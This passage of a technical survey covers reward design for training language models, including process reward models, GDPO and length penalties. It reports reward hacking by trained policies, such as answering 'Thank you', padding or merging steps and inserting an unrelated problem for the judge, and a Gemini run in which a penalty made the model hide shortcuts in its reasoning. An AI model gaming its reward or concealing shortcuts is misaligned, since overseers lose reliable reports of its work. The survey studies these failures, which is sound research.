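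The rewards also treated early failures differently. A program that fails an early test but handles many easy cases can have a high pass rate, but it scores low if counting stops at the first failure. Stopping there may filter out some of the unproductive programs that the pass rate reinforces, although a slow program that fails only on the last, largest inputs would still score well.

The training data differed too. About half of the prompts in the second study contained one of the model's earlier attempts, often with a failed test, and asked for a better program. This probably doesn't explain the result, because a model trained with the squared reward on ordinary problems alone scored 67.0% and 58.0%, still better than the binary reward with the extra prompts. Neither study tried the other's scoring rule, so we don't know how much each remaining difference matters.

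Successes were also scarce in the Lua experiment, where partial credit backfired, so scarcity can't be the whole explanation. The Lua experiment differed in how easily the model could earn credit without making progress. Printing "0" brings a program no closer to solving a contest problem, whereas a Kaggle program usually has to load its data before it can produce good predictions. Passing a test falls between the two, because a program may pass by using part of the right method or by taking a shortcut that will never solve the whole problem.

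## Scoring each reasoning step

An outcome reward treats every step of a wrong solution alike. A process reward scores each step separately, so an update can discourage the mistakes and leave the sound steps alone. Tests can measure a program's pass rate but can't check a line of reasoning, so the scores usually come from a second network, called a process reward model, which also makes mistakes.

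### How a process reward model learns

A process reward model scores a new reasoning step, given the problem and the steps so far. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes training labels that record whether the step is correct from those that record how likely it is to lead to the right answer.

People often provide the correctness labels. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, used PRM800K, a public set of about 800,000 human judgements of steps in maths solutions. They replaced the last layer of a 7-billion-parameter maths model with one that outputs a score, then trained the new layer alone before training the whole network.

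Sampling can provide labels for the chance of success. A program continues the solution several times from the end of a step and counts how many continuations reach the right answer. If six of eight do, the step gets 0.75. This requires no human judgement but a lot of computation. It can also give a wrong step a high score, because the model may correct the mistake later.

In reinforcement learning, the usual method attaches each score to the last token of its step. A step's return is its own score plus the scores of all later steps, so steps in the same solution can get different advantages.

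### Ranking answers and training on scores

In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared process and outcome feedback on school maths problems. The two led to similar numbers of wrong final answers, but sound reasoning required process feedback or a reward model that imitated it. Among their best system's solutions with the right final answer, 3.4% had faulty reasoning, down from 14.0% in the best earlier work.

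The best-known result in favour of process rewards came a year later from Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, who created PRM800K. They sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 maths problems and used a reward model to choose one for each problem. The process reward model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a model trained only on final answers. They didn't use the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions.

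Training is a harder test of a reward model than ranking finished answers. When the reward model ranks answers, it chooses from a fixed set, so its mistakes matter only if the set includes an answer it overrates. During training, the policy changes in response to the scores and can move towards whatever the reward model overrates. Liu and colleagues conclude that process reward models have a clearer advantage in choosing answers than in reinforcement learning.

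The paper on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts, for three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, a learned reward model leads to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without doing the task better, and retraining the reward model to prevent this complicates training. The team still found such models useful for ranking answers. A year earlier, Shao and colleagues, also at DeepSeek, had reported slightly better results from GRPO with step scores than with outcome scores, so the company's evidence was mixed.

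### How a sum can favour a wrong answer

Suppose one solution has four correct steps, each scored 0.9, and another has nine correct steps, each scored 0.8, and one wrong step scored 0.1. If the reward is the sum of the step scores, the learner gets 3.6 for the first solution and 7.3 for the second, about twice as much for the solution with the mistake. Adding the scores causes this problem, even though the reward model scored every step sensibly.

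Cheng and colleagues show how this affected a real solution with a wrong final answer. Its first three steps set out a plan and the other six carried it out, with several errors. With summed scores and no baseline, the planning steps had advantages of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while every later step had a negative advantage, and updates like this teach the model to plan and then stop.

Their method, PURE, values a solution by its worst step. The return of step t is

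min(r_t, …, r_n) up to and including the worst step, and 0 after it

where r_t is the score of step t and n is the number of steps. The short solution is now worth 0.9 and the long one 0.1. In the real example, the minimum gives all nine steps negative advantages, and the first wrong step gets the lowest.

To avoid rewriting the learning algorithm, Cheng and colleagues approximate the minimum by changing the scores before adding them up:

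r_i* = r_i · e^(−r_i/T) / Σ e^(−r_j/T)

When T is small, almost all the weight falls on the lowest score. At the paper's setting of T = 0.1, the two solutions get totals of 0.9 and about 0.11.

With summed scores, training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the model's average on five maths benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. Training on the minimum worked much better:

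| Model | Before training | True answers only | Step scores only | Step scores, plus true answers for 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

Runs with step scores also needed only about 30% as many updates as training on true answers to reach a given accuracy. The 53.3% is less convincing because nearly all of its lead comes from one contest with 40 problems. On the other four benchmarks, the three ways of training that model differ by less than a point on average. The two other models provide better evidence for combining the rewards, since both did at least as well on every benchmark with the combined rewards as with true answers alone.

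### Rising process reward, falling success

Taking the minimum only delayed reward hacking. After about 270 updates on step scores alone, the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing. The reward model processes text from left to right, so it scored these openings without information about whether a solution would follow.

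Even the choice of baseline created an exploit. In one version, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average step score of the other solutions from every step. If that average is 0.1 and two solutions each total 0.5, one with five steps ends up with 0 and one with a single step ends up with 0.4. The model learned to write its whole solution as one long step, which defeated the purpose of scoring steps.

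Using true answers didn't remove every problem either. When the researchers doubled the weight of the step scores in the combined method, the model began to produce long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker still marked correct. Training collapsed within five updates of the first such solutions.

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, measured the same divergence in a text game where an agent does household tasks, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The process reward model was trained on 10,000 of the agent's attempts to predict, after each action, the eventual reward. When the agent trained on these predictions for too long, its success rate fell from 82% to 70% while its process reward kept rising. The reward rose in the same way under several reward models trained on different parts of the data, so comparing them did not reveal the problem.

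The remedy was to stop training, collect new attempts with the improved agent and retrain the reward model on them. Over three rounds, the 3-billion-parameter agent's success rate rose from 64.9% to 88.1%. Step scores can therefore improve an agent substantially if someone keeps measuring how often it actually succeeds and updates the scores as its policy changes.

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, used a reward model that writes a short check of each step and then a verdict on the whole solution. They tried several ways of turning its output into a reward, and each had its own exploit:

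| Reward | What the policy learned |
|---|---|
| Final verdict, no format rules | To add an unrelated problem it could solve, which the reward model then judged instead |
| 60% verdict, 40% share of correct steps | To split simple arithmetic into many steps |
| Verdict plus step scores divided by the number of steps | To put the whole solution in one step |

In the second case, a solution to one problem grew from 19 steps to 39. An average doesn't grow with length as a sum does, but padding still dilutes mistakes. Three wrong steps out of 19 leave 84% correct, and three out of 39 leave 92%.

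With format rules in place, the verdict alone produced an average of 47.4% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on true answers. The method achieved this without using the true answers, although models larger than the policy supplied both the labels and the verdicts. The result doesn't show that separate rewards for steps help, because every token in a solution got the same advantage.

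### Why training on step scores alone may collapse

*PRPO* (Ding, Lv and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different explanation for answers that shrink to nothing. In their analysis, each step's advantage is its own score minus an average, with no credit for later steps. Suppose five opening steps have advantages of −0.2 and the sixth has +0.6. The total is −0.4, so the updates make the whole sequence less likely, and the model reaches the good sixth step less often. Early steps that are necessary but score below average disappear, and answers get shorter.

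They present this as a hypothesis, and their direct evidence is one run in which a 7-billion-parameter model ended up writing short, meaningless strings. A reward model that overrates empty replies would have the same effect, so the run doesn't show which explanation is right.

Their method puts the step scores on a fixed scale and adds the outcome advantage to every token. If one solution in a group of four is correct, all its steps gain 0.75 and the steps of the others lose 0.25. On 500 maths problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 64.4%, compared with 61.2% for GRPO and 64.2% for PURE, which solved one problem fewer.

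Another experiment changed only where one step ends and the next begins. The 64.4% came from splitting solutions where the model was most uncertain about the next token. Splitting them into equal parts reduced accuracy to 29.8%, and splitting them at random reduced it to 2.4%, both below the 49.8% the model scored before training. This supports the DeepSeek team's complaint that steps are hard to define, since a poor definition did far more damage than having no step scores.

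### How much an outcome reward loses in theory

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that a learner that sees only the total reward of each attempt may need little more data than one that sees the reward for every step. Their learner takes a fixed set of past attempts, finds step rewards whose sums best match the recorded totals, and gives these estimates to an ordinary learning algorithm.

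For any policy π, the error in its estimated return is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of attempts, |R| is the number of reward functions the learner considers, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. C measures how well the data cover π. It is the largest ratio of how often π takes an action in some state to how often the data-collecting policy did. Doubling the number of steps can multiply the attempts needed by eight, which is much slower than exponential growth.

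Surprisingly, C compares single steps rather than whole attempts. If π is twice as likely as the old policy to take each of 20 actions, it is about a million times as likely to produce the whole attempt. But if many routes pass through the same states, the ratio for each step can stay near 2. Shared states also expose errors in the estimated rewards, because two errors that cancel out in one attempt will show up in another that contains only one of them.

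Language models lack this advantage, because the state is the entire text so far and two different openings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that, at the level of tokens, covering the steps means covering whole attempts. C can therefore be enormous for language models, the application that prompted the debate. The theorem also defines process reward as the task's own reward, divided among the steps, so it doesn't cover the value of extra information such as a person's judgement that a step is illogical.

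A fixed set of attempts also doesn't raise the problem of exploration. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied a learner that collects its own data. If a small amount of data can cover every policy the learner might try, it needs at most about H times as many attempts with outcome rewards as with step rewards. But they also constructed two-step tasks, with d parameters in the reward function, where the number of attempts needed grows with d² under step rewards and exponentially with d under outcome rewards. They also show that a learner that first fits a reward model and then explores with it can get stuck permanently, because it never collects the data that would correct the model.

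Their solution fits the reward model and the return estimates together, which takes too much computation for large networks. Practical algorithms such as GRPO don't do this. Jia and colleagues suggest that any advantage of process rewards in experiments probably comes from such algorithmic limits, but engineers still have to train models with the available algorithms.

### Scoring progress instead of position

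Even accurate step scores can lead to the wrong policy if they measure the wrong thing. Jia and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses between states B and C and then takes one more action. The best action earns 1 in B and 2/3 in C. The scores come from a weaker reference policy, which would earn 0 in B and 1/2 in C, so they favour C even though the agent could earn more in B.

One way to score a step is by the reward that the reference policy would go on to earn after it. Another is by the change in that expected reward, which is the step's advantage under the reference policy:

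| Choice, followed by the best action | Real reward | Sum of expected rewards | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| C | 0.67 | 0.5 + 0.67 = 1.17 | 0.5 + 0.17 = 0.67 |

Adding up expected rewards makes C look better because it counts the agent's good position in C twice. Adding up the changes in expected reward gives the right order. Jia and colleagues proved that this holds for any reference policy, because the changes always sum to the agent's real return minus the reference policy's. Potential-based shaping relies on the same cancellation, with the reference policy's expected return as the potential. Retraining the scores after each round, as Choudhury did, would also correct this example, because B is worth 1 under a policy that acts well there.

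Amrith Setlur and colleagues had made the practical case for scoring progress in *Rewarding Progress* (2024). They measure a step's progress by how much it changes the chance that a separate model, the prover, will reach the right answer. The prover should be neither too strong nor too weak, because a very strong one recovers from any mistake and a very weak one always fails, so the steps don't change its chances. In reinforcement learning, training with these scores was five to six times as sample-efficient as training with an outcome reward model and raised accuracy by more than 6%.

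### Learning step scores from final answers

PRIME (Ganqu Cui and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for step labels by training its reward model only on whether final answers are right. Each token's score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between the token's probability under the reward model and under a reference model. Training adjusts the reward model so that the sum of these scores predicts whether the answer is correct. Since every new attempt is labelled right or wrong, the reward model can keep learning alongside the policy, which makes its weaknesses harder for the policy to exploit. Cui and colleagues reported that PRIME needed 40% as many updates as outcome rewards to reach the same training reward.

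Scores learned this way aren't necessarily good at finding mistakes. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a maths solution, or recognise that there is none. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a reward model from the PRIME project scored 34.5 out of 100. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a model to predict the outcome from an unfinished solution, and marks a step as wrong when the model's confidence drops. This method scored 45.3 in the same comparison, even with 197,000 training solutions.

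TIPS, a method Fan and colleagues published in September 2026, did much better with 3,200 solutions. The model reasons about a solution in writing, labels each step and then predicts whether the final answer is right. Its reward depends only on that prediction. Checking the steps usually helps it predict the outcome, so training also improves the checks. A 4-billion-parameter model's score on ProcessBench rose from 60.3 to 85.2.

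Their analysis shows when this should work. The written reasoning must contain at least this much information about which steps are correct:

(uncertainty about the outcome before reasoning) − (uncertainty due to prediction errors) − (uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the step labels are known)

Suppose the first term is 1 bit, the second is 0.47 bits because the predictions are wrong 10% of the time, and the third is 0.2 bits. The reasoning must then contain at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.2 = 0.33 bits of information about the steps. The third term is small in mathematics, where one wrong step usually ruins the answer. It can be large when an agent recovers from mistakes, and TIPS raised the same model's average on a benchmark of agent tasks by only 5.4 points. Fan and colleagues tested TIPS on finding errors and on choosing between answers, where no policy is trained on the scores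 and could learn to exploit them.

### Paying for good steps only when the answer is right

A simple safeguard is to pay the process reward only for correct answers. One such reward is

outcome × (1 + 0.5 × process score)

where the outcome is 0 or 1 and the process score lies between 0 and 1. A wrong answer gets 0 however good its steps look, and a right answer gets between 1 and 1.5. "Thank you" therefore earns nothing. Posterior-GRPO, a 2025 method for training models to write code, uses a gate of this kind, and its developers reported better results than with outcome rewards alone.

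The gate removes the main benefit of partial credit, because when all four solutions in a group are wrong, they all get 0 and the model learns nothing. The process score matters most when all four are right. If their process scores are 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, their rewards are 1.45, 1.3, 1.3 and 1.3. GRPO turns these into advantages of 1.73 for the first solution and −0.58 for each of the others. Three correct solutions become less likely because a fallible reward model scored the other one slightly higher. RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, gives those three an advantage of only −0.05.

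Rahman and colleagues applied a similar idea to single steps. If the verdict on a solution gives it a positive advantage, training makes only the steps marked correct more likely. If the advantage is negative, training makes only the steps marked wrong less likely. This method scored 44.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 41.1% when every step got the same advantage and 38% for training on true answers.

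Without a penalty for extra steps, however, the policy again wrote longer and longer solutions. The reward model detected few of the errors in them, so almost every step in an approved solution counted as correct. The approval also came from the reward model, so a policy that exploited the reward model's errors could pass the gate with a wrong answer.

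## Several rewards or losses trained together

Designers add rewards more often than they multiply them. A maths answer might earn 1 point for being correct, 1 for staying under a length limit and 1 for putting the result in the right place. GRPO then compares the totals, which don't show which requirements each answer met. GRPO's normalisation can also hide how many requirements an answer met.

### What a total leaves out

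Suppose a model writes two answers, and each can earn 1 for correctness and 1 for format. If one answer earns nothing and the other earns one reward, the totals are 0 and 1. If the other earns both, the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −1 and +1 in both cases, because the advantages in a group of two don't depend on the size of the difference.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, argue that an answer that meets both requirements should get a stronger push than one that meets only one. Their method, group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO), normalises each reward separately and adds the results:

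A_i = Σ_k w_k · (r_k,i − mean(r_k)) / std(r_k)

Here r_k,i is the score of rollout i on reward k, and w_k is the weight of that reward. When the better answer earns both rewards, each reward contributes +1 to the better answer and −1 to the other, so the advantages are +2 and −2. When the answers differ on only one reward, the other reward contributes nothing, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The paper gives 0.71 and 1.41 instead of 1 and 2 because it uses the sample standard deviation. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that adding rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

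The advantages before that final step, with equal weights, are:

| First answer | Second answer | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns one reward | Earns neither | +1, −1 | +1, −1 |
| Earns both rewards | Earns neither | +1, −1 | +2, −2 |
| Correct, bad format | Wrong, good format | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Correct, format score 0.90 | Wrong, format score 0.91 | +1, −1 | 0, 0 |

In the third row, both totals are 1, so GRPO gives both answers an advantage of zero. GDPO gives the correct answer +1 for correctness and −1 for format, which cancel. The same happens in a larger group if every answer earns exactly one of two yes-or-no rewards, because each answer's two advantages are then equal and opposite. For example, if three answers have correctness scores of 1, 1 and 0 and format scores of 0, 0 and 1, each answer's advantages sum to zero when the rewards have equal weights. Liu and colleagues say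 that GDPO would give these answers non-zero advantages, but that is true only of each reward separately.

Unequal weights break the tie. If format counts half as much as correctness, GDPO gives the correct answer +0.5 and the wrong one −0.5. GRPO gives them +1 and −1, and would still do so if format counted 99% as much as correctness.

In the last row, GDPO does worse because it normalises each reward separately, which gives a difference of 0.01 in the format score the same weight as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. Yes-or-no rewards avoid this problem, but graded scores from a judge may not.

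The opposite problem is that one reward varies much more than the others and dominates the total. *MO-GRPO* (2025) found that GRPO can then improve one objective at the expense of the rest. Its method rescales each reward according to its variance so that all contribute evenly. This helps only if the designer cares equally about the objectives and trusts every score.

### How GDPO performed

In the first experiment by Liu and colleagues, models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters learned to call software tools. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. Over five runs, the smaller model averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. For the larger model, GDPO's advantage over GRPO was less than two points in accuracy and less than one in format.

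A simpler way to preserve the difference between one reward and two is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. In the same task, GRPO without the division reached 29.3% accuracy but scored 0% on format. In other tasks, the division is harmful. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) tested models that estimate the probability of a random outcome. Standard GRPO made the models overconfident, and the average gap between their stated probabilities and the observed frequencies was 0.239. Without the division, the gap was 0.002 and accuracy was the same.

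The second experiment used about 40,000 competition maths problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn. Under both GRPO and GDPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was earning almost all of it within 100 updates, while its correctness fell. Correctness later recovered under both methods, but it recovered further under GDPO, and under GRPO it started to fall again after about 400 updates.

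On AIME, a hard contest with 30 problems, GDPO beat GRPO by 2.3 to 6.3 points for all three models tested. All three still scored lower than before training under either method, so GDPO reduced the accuracy lost to the length reward on the hardest problems but did not eliminate the loss. On four other benchmarks, the two methods differed by less than a point for the two larger models.

Lowering the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference to how often answers exceeded the limit. Only at 0.25 did the model clearly write more long answers. A more effective change was to give the length reward only for correct answers, like the gate on process scores. These are the AIME results for a 7-billion-parameter model:

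| Training | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Length reward for any answer, GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Length reward for any answer, GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Length reward for correct answers only, GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Length reward for correct answers only, GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With this condition, a short wrong answer earns no reward, so the model can't gain an easy reward on hard problems by writing short answers without solving them. The third row of the earlier table also stops cancelling if format is rewarded only when the answer is correct. The weights became more useful too, as lowering the weight of the conditional length reward steadily increased the share of long answers.

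The third experiment trained a model to write programs. The rewards were the pass rate, a length reward for fully correct programs and, in some runs, a reward of 1 for any program that ran without an error. With the first two rewards, GDPO's pass rate was 1 to 3 percentage points higher than GRPO's on four benchmarks. With all three, their pass rates were similar, but fewer of GDPO's programs crashed and fewer of its answers exceeded the length limit.

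Under GDPO, the reward for running without an error reduced both crashes and the pass rate on all four benchmarks. On one of them, the pass rate fell from 48.4% to 45.1%. In the Lua experiment, a much smaller reward for running had led a model to print "0". The harm was far milder here, probably because this model could already get substantial reward from the pass rate.

*APE* (2026) later used GDPO to train models that improve prompts for image generation, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) used it to train a model that searches for information.

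### When a correction moves the error elsewhere

Normalising rewards can't stop a quality from declining if no reward measures it. In one small experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct was trained with GRPO on 100 school maths problems and rewarded only for putting its answer between the requested tags. The share of replies in the right format rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025.

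A reward for accuracy alone had the reverse effect. Accuracy rose from 0.258 to 0.335, and correct format fell from 0.390 to 0.062. When accuracy made up 70% of the reward and format 30%, both improved, to 0.325 and 0.838. Each result comes from a single run with a small test set, so small differences mean little. But accuracy fell sharply under the format reward alone, and adding a second reward prevented this.

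Penalties have side effects as well. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, studied a common correction for reward models that overrate long answers. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on the reward

reward model's score − λ · (number of tokens / 100)

and compared λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four runs of each. As λ rose from 0 to 8, these averages changed:

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
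|---|---|---|
| Length of answer | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same, so a developer who checked only that test and answer length would have called the correction a success.

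One likely reason is that expressions of doubt take up tokens. A penalty on length discourages them, and the reward model may then score the shorter answer as more confident. The general mechanism follows from the policy that is best under a KL penalty of strength β:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(R(y)/β)

Here π_ref is the starting model and R(y) is the reward for answer y. Suppose that the features of the starting model's answers follow a joint normal distribution and that the reward is a weighted sum of them. Subtracting λ times the length then changes the average of any other feature by

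−λ · Cov(length, feature) / β

When λ is 0.5 and β is 1, average hedging falls by 0.2 if its covariance with length is 0.4, and the average number of correct facts falls by 0.15 if its covariance with length is 0.3. If longer answers instead contain fewer correct facts, the same penalty improves the answers.

The effect therefore depends on the starting model as well as the reward. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably predict the effect, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer. They construct four starting models that share the same reward, penalty and test set, so every such test gives the same result for all four. After training with the penalty, two models do better than they would have without it and two do worse. One model in each pair also changes in a way the penalty didn't target.

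They also retested a published length correction on five reward models. Across all answers to all prompts, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five models now favoured shorter ones, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before the correction. GRPO also compares answers to the same prompt, so the correlation across all prompts would be misleading there. They surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving the problem elsewhere.

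Their remedy is to apply the corrected reward to a real model, either by training the model on it or by using it to choose among answers, and then measure correctness and features that the correction didn't target. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). This can still miss changes in unmeasured features.

A training error at Google had a similar effect on the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to this reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, but the model could have been taking fewer shortcuts or just mentioning them less.

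The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts grew by the same proportion, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled.

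In a comparable run where the scoring process could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in the penalised run. The penalised run was small and wasn't part of any production model, and Google cites it as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A developer could have used the mentions to find and fix the shortcuts, but the penalty made the mentions less reliable.

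### Separate value estimates for separate rewards

Value-learning algorithms can keep a separate Q-value for each reward and choose the action whose Q-values have the highest sum. In 2003, Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars showed that this can lead to bad choices if the algorithm learns each Q-value as though the agent will later maximise only that reward.

Suppose an agent can go left for 1 unit of reward A, go right for 1 unit of reward B, or go up for 0.6 of each. Any of these ends the attempt. It can also wait for a step, with a discount factor of 0.9:

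| Action | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Up | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The estimate of A for waiting is based on the agent going left next, and the estimate of B is based on it going right. The agent can't do both, but waiting has the highest sum of the two estimates. The agent faces the same choice after every step, so it waits forever and receives no reward.

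The problem is that each estimate uses its own best future action, and

Σ_k max_a Q_k(s, a) ≥ max_a Σ_k Q_k(s, a)

The two sides are equal only if a single action is best for every reward. Russell and Zimdars solve this by estimating each reward's value under the policy the whole agent follows. The separate estimates then add up to the correct value for that policy. If the agent will go up after waiting, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 for each reward, or 1.08 in total, which is less than the 1.2 for going up immediately. GDPO avoids this error because it scores every reward on the same finished answers, which all come from the current policy.

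Splitting the reward can still make learning much easier. In 2017, Harm van Seijen and colleagues at Microsoft Maluuba split the score in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man among more than 150 separate estimates, each covering something simple, such as one pellet. Helped by built-in knowledge about the game, their agent reached the maximum score of 999,990.

### How an auxiliary loss changes the main one

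The immediate effect of an auxiliary loss on the main task depends on the angle between the gradients of the two losses. Let L be the main loss, g its gradient and h the gradient of the auxiliary loss. Training on the sum of the two losses, with weight λ on the auxiliary loss and step size η, changes the parameters by −η(g + λh). For a small step, the change in L is approximately its gradient times the change in the parameters:

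ΔL ≈ g · [−η(g + λh)] = −η(|g|² + λ g·h)

The first term is the improvement from the main gradient alone. The auxiliary loss adds to this improvement when g·h is positive, has no immediate effect when g·h is zero, and slows the improvement when g·h is negative. If λ g·h is below −|g|², the auxiliary loss makes the main loss worse.

If g = (1, 0), h = (−2, 1) and λ = 1, then |g|² is 1 and g·h is −2, so the main loss changes by −η(1 − 2) = +η. The combined step makes the main task worse, although each gradient is correct for its own loss. With these gradients, any λ above 0.5 increases the main loss. If h were (2, 1) instead, the change would be −3η, three times the improvement from the main gradient alone.

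In 2018, Yunshu Du and colleagues proposed a gate that checks the angle between the main and auxiliary gradients before every update. The simplest version uses the auxiliary gradient only when the cosine of that angle isn't negative. A smoother version also multiplies the auxiliary gradient by the cosine. In the harmful example, the cosine is −2/√5, or about −0.89, so both versions drop the auxiliary gradient. Du and colleagues proved that, under standard conditions, training with the gate still converges to a point where the main gradient is zero. They also showed that the gate helped in image classification and reinforcement learning.

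Dropping h entirely also discards its second component, which doesn't conflict with the main task. Projection keeps that part by subtracting only the component of h that points against g:

h′ = h − (g·h / |g|²) · g

Here h′ is (−2, 1) + 2 · (1, 0) = (0, 1). The 2020 method of Tianhe Yu and colleagues, known as gradient surgery, treats the tasks as equally important and so projects each gradient against the other. In the example this turns g into (0.2, 0.4). With λ = 1, the four kinds of update compare as follows:

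| Update | Direction before multiplying by −η | Change in main loss | Change in auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add both gradients | (−1, 1) | +η | −3η |
| Drop the auxiliary gradient | (1, 0) | −η | +2η |
| Project only the auxiliary gradient | (1, 1) | −η | +η |
| Project both gradients | (0.2, 1.4) | −0.2η | −η |

Projecting both gradients improves both losses but gives up 80% of the progress on the main task. That may be a fair compromise when a model has to do both tasks well. When the auxiliary task exists only to help the main one, projecting only the auxiliary gradient is more suitable.

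These checks cover only the first-order effect of a single step. Even a perpendicular auxiliary gradient can raise the main loss if that loss curves sharply in its direction. With η = 0.1, the update (1, 1) lowers the main loss by 0.1 to first order. If the curvature along the second coordinate is 30, the second-order term adds ½ × 0.1² × 30 = 0.15, so the loss rises by 0.05, which a smaller step would avoid.

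The opposite mistake is to reject a loss that would help later. An auxiliary task may build features that the main task can't use until the policy has improved, so a gradient that conflicts with the main task now may still be worth following. The checks are also least reliable when the reward is sparse. If every rollout in a batch fails, the main-task gradient g is zero and the angle is undefined. If one succeeds by luck, g is mostly noise, and its angle to the auxiliary gradient h may be close to random. A gate could then drop a useful auxiliary loss in about half of the updates, just when extra information would help most.

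Auxiliary losses can greatly speed up learning when rewards are sparse. UNREAL, an agent DeepMind published in 2016, learned its main task while also learning to predict upcoming rewards and to control changes in the image on its screen. In a set of three-dimensional mazes, it learned on average about ten times as fast as the previous best agent.

### When predicting a hidden state helps

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) tests how the value of an auxiliary loss depends on how much an agent has to remember. In one group of tasks, the agent and its environment write a binary number one digit at a time, with a random draw deciding which of them writes each digit. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the finished number is divisible by k, and 0 otherwise. It sees every digit but only has to remember the remainder so far, because each new digit doubles the remainder and adds 0 or 1,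 modulo k. For k = 2 the last digit is enough, while for k = 11 the agent must track 11 possible remainders.

Allchin could compute the best possible success rate exactly and divide each agent's success rate by it. Allchin also used a simple classifier to test whether the current remainder could be read from the network's internal features. This test distinguishes an agent that hasn't learned the remainder from one that has learned it but acts badly. The network had only about 63,000 parameters, but supervised training could teach it to track the remainder perfectly for every k tested, so any failure to do so came from the reinforcement learning.

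The auxiliary loss trained the network to predict the true remainder after every digit. With the learning algorithm PPO, this added almost nothing for small k, because the network had already learned most of what it needed from the reward alone. It learned less from the reward as k rose. At k = 11, the remainder was only about a third as readable after training on reward alone as after training with the auxiliary loss, measured by how far the classifier beat guessing the most common remainder. The auxiliary loss's benefit to the agent's success rate also grew with k, from about zero to its largest on the hardest tasks.

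A weaker learning algorithm, A2C, needed help even on easy tasks. For k = 3, it scored 0.51 of the best possible success rate, barely above the 0.48 for random play. Five times as much training raised this to 0.95 without any auxiliary loss. In a task where the number of 1s had to be even, the same extra training left the agent at the level of random play. An auxiliary loss may therefore do no more than a longer run would, so the longer run is worth trying first.

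Allchin also supplied the hidden information through a shaping reward, using the best achievable chance of success from each true state as the potential. On the two easier tasks, shaping made the state about as readable as the auxiliary loss did. The classifier beat guessing by 30 and 35 percentage points with shaping, and by 28 and 36 with the loss. Both methods require the true state, which a designer usually doesn't know.

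Losses that don't need this knowledge gave mixed results. One trained the network to predict the digit written at the current step. About half of these digits were random and therefore unrelated to the remainder. This loss didn't help on the easier tasks and could lower the reward.

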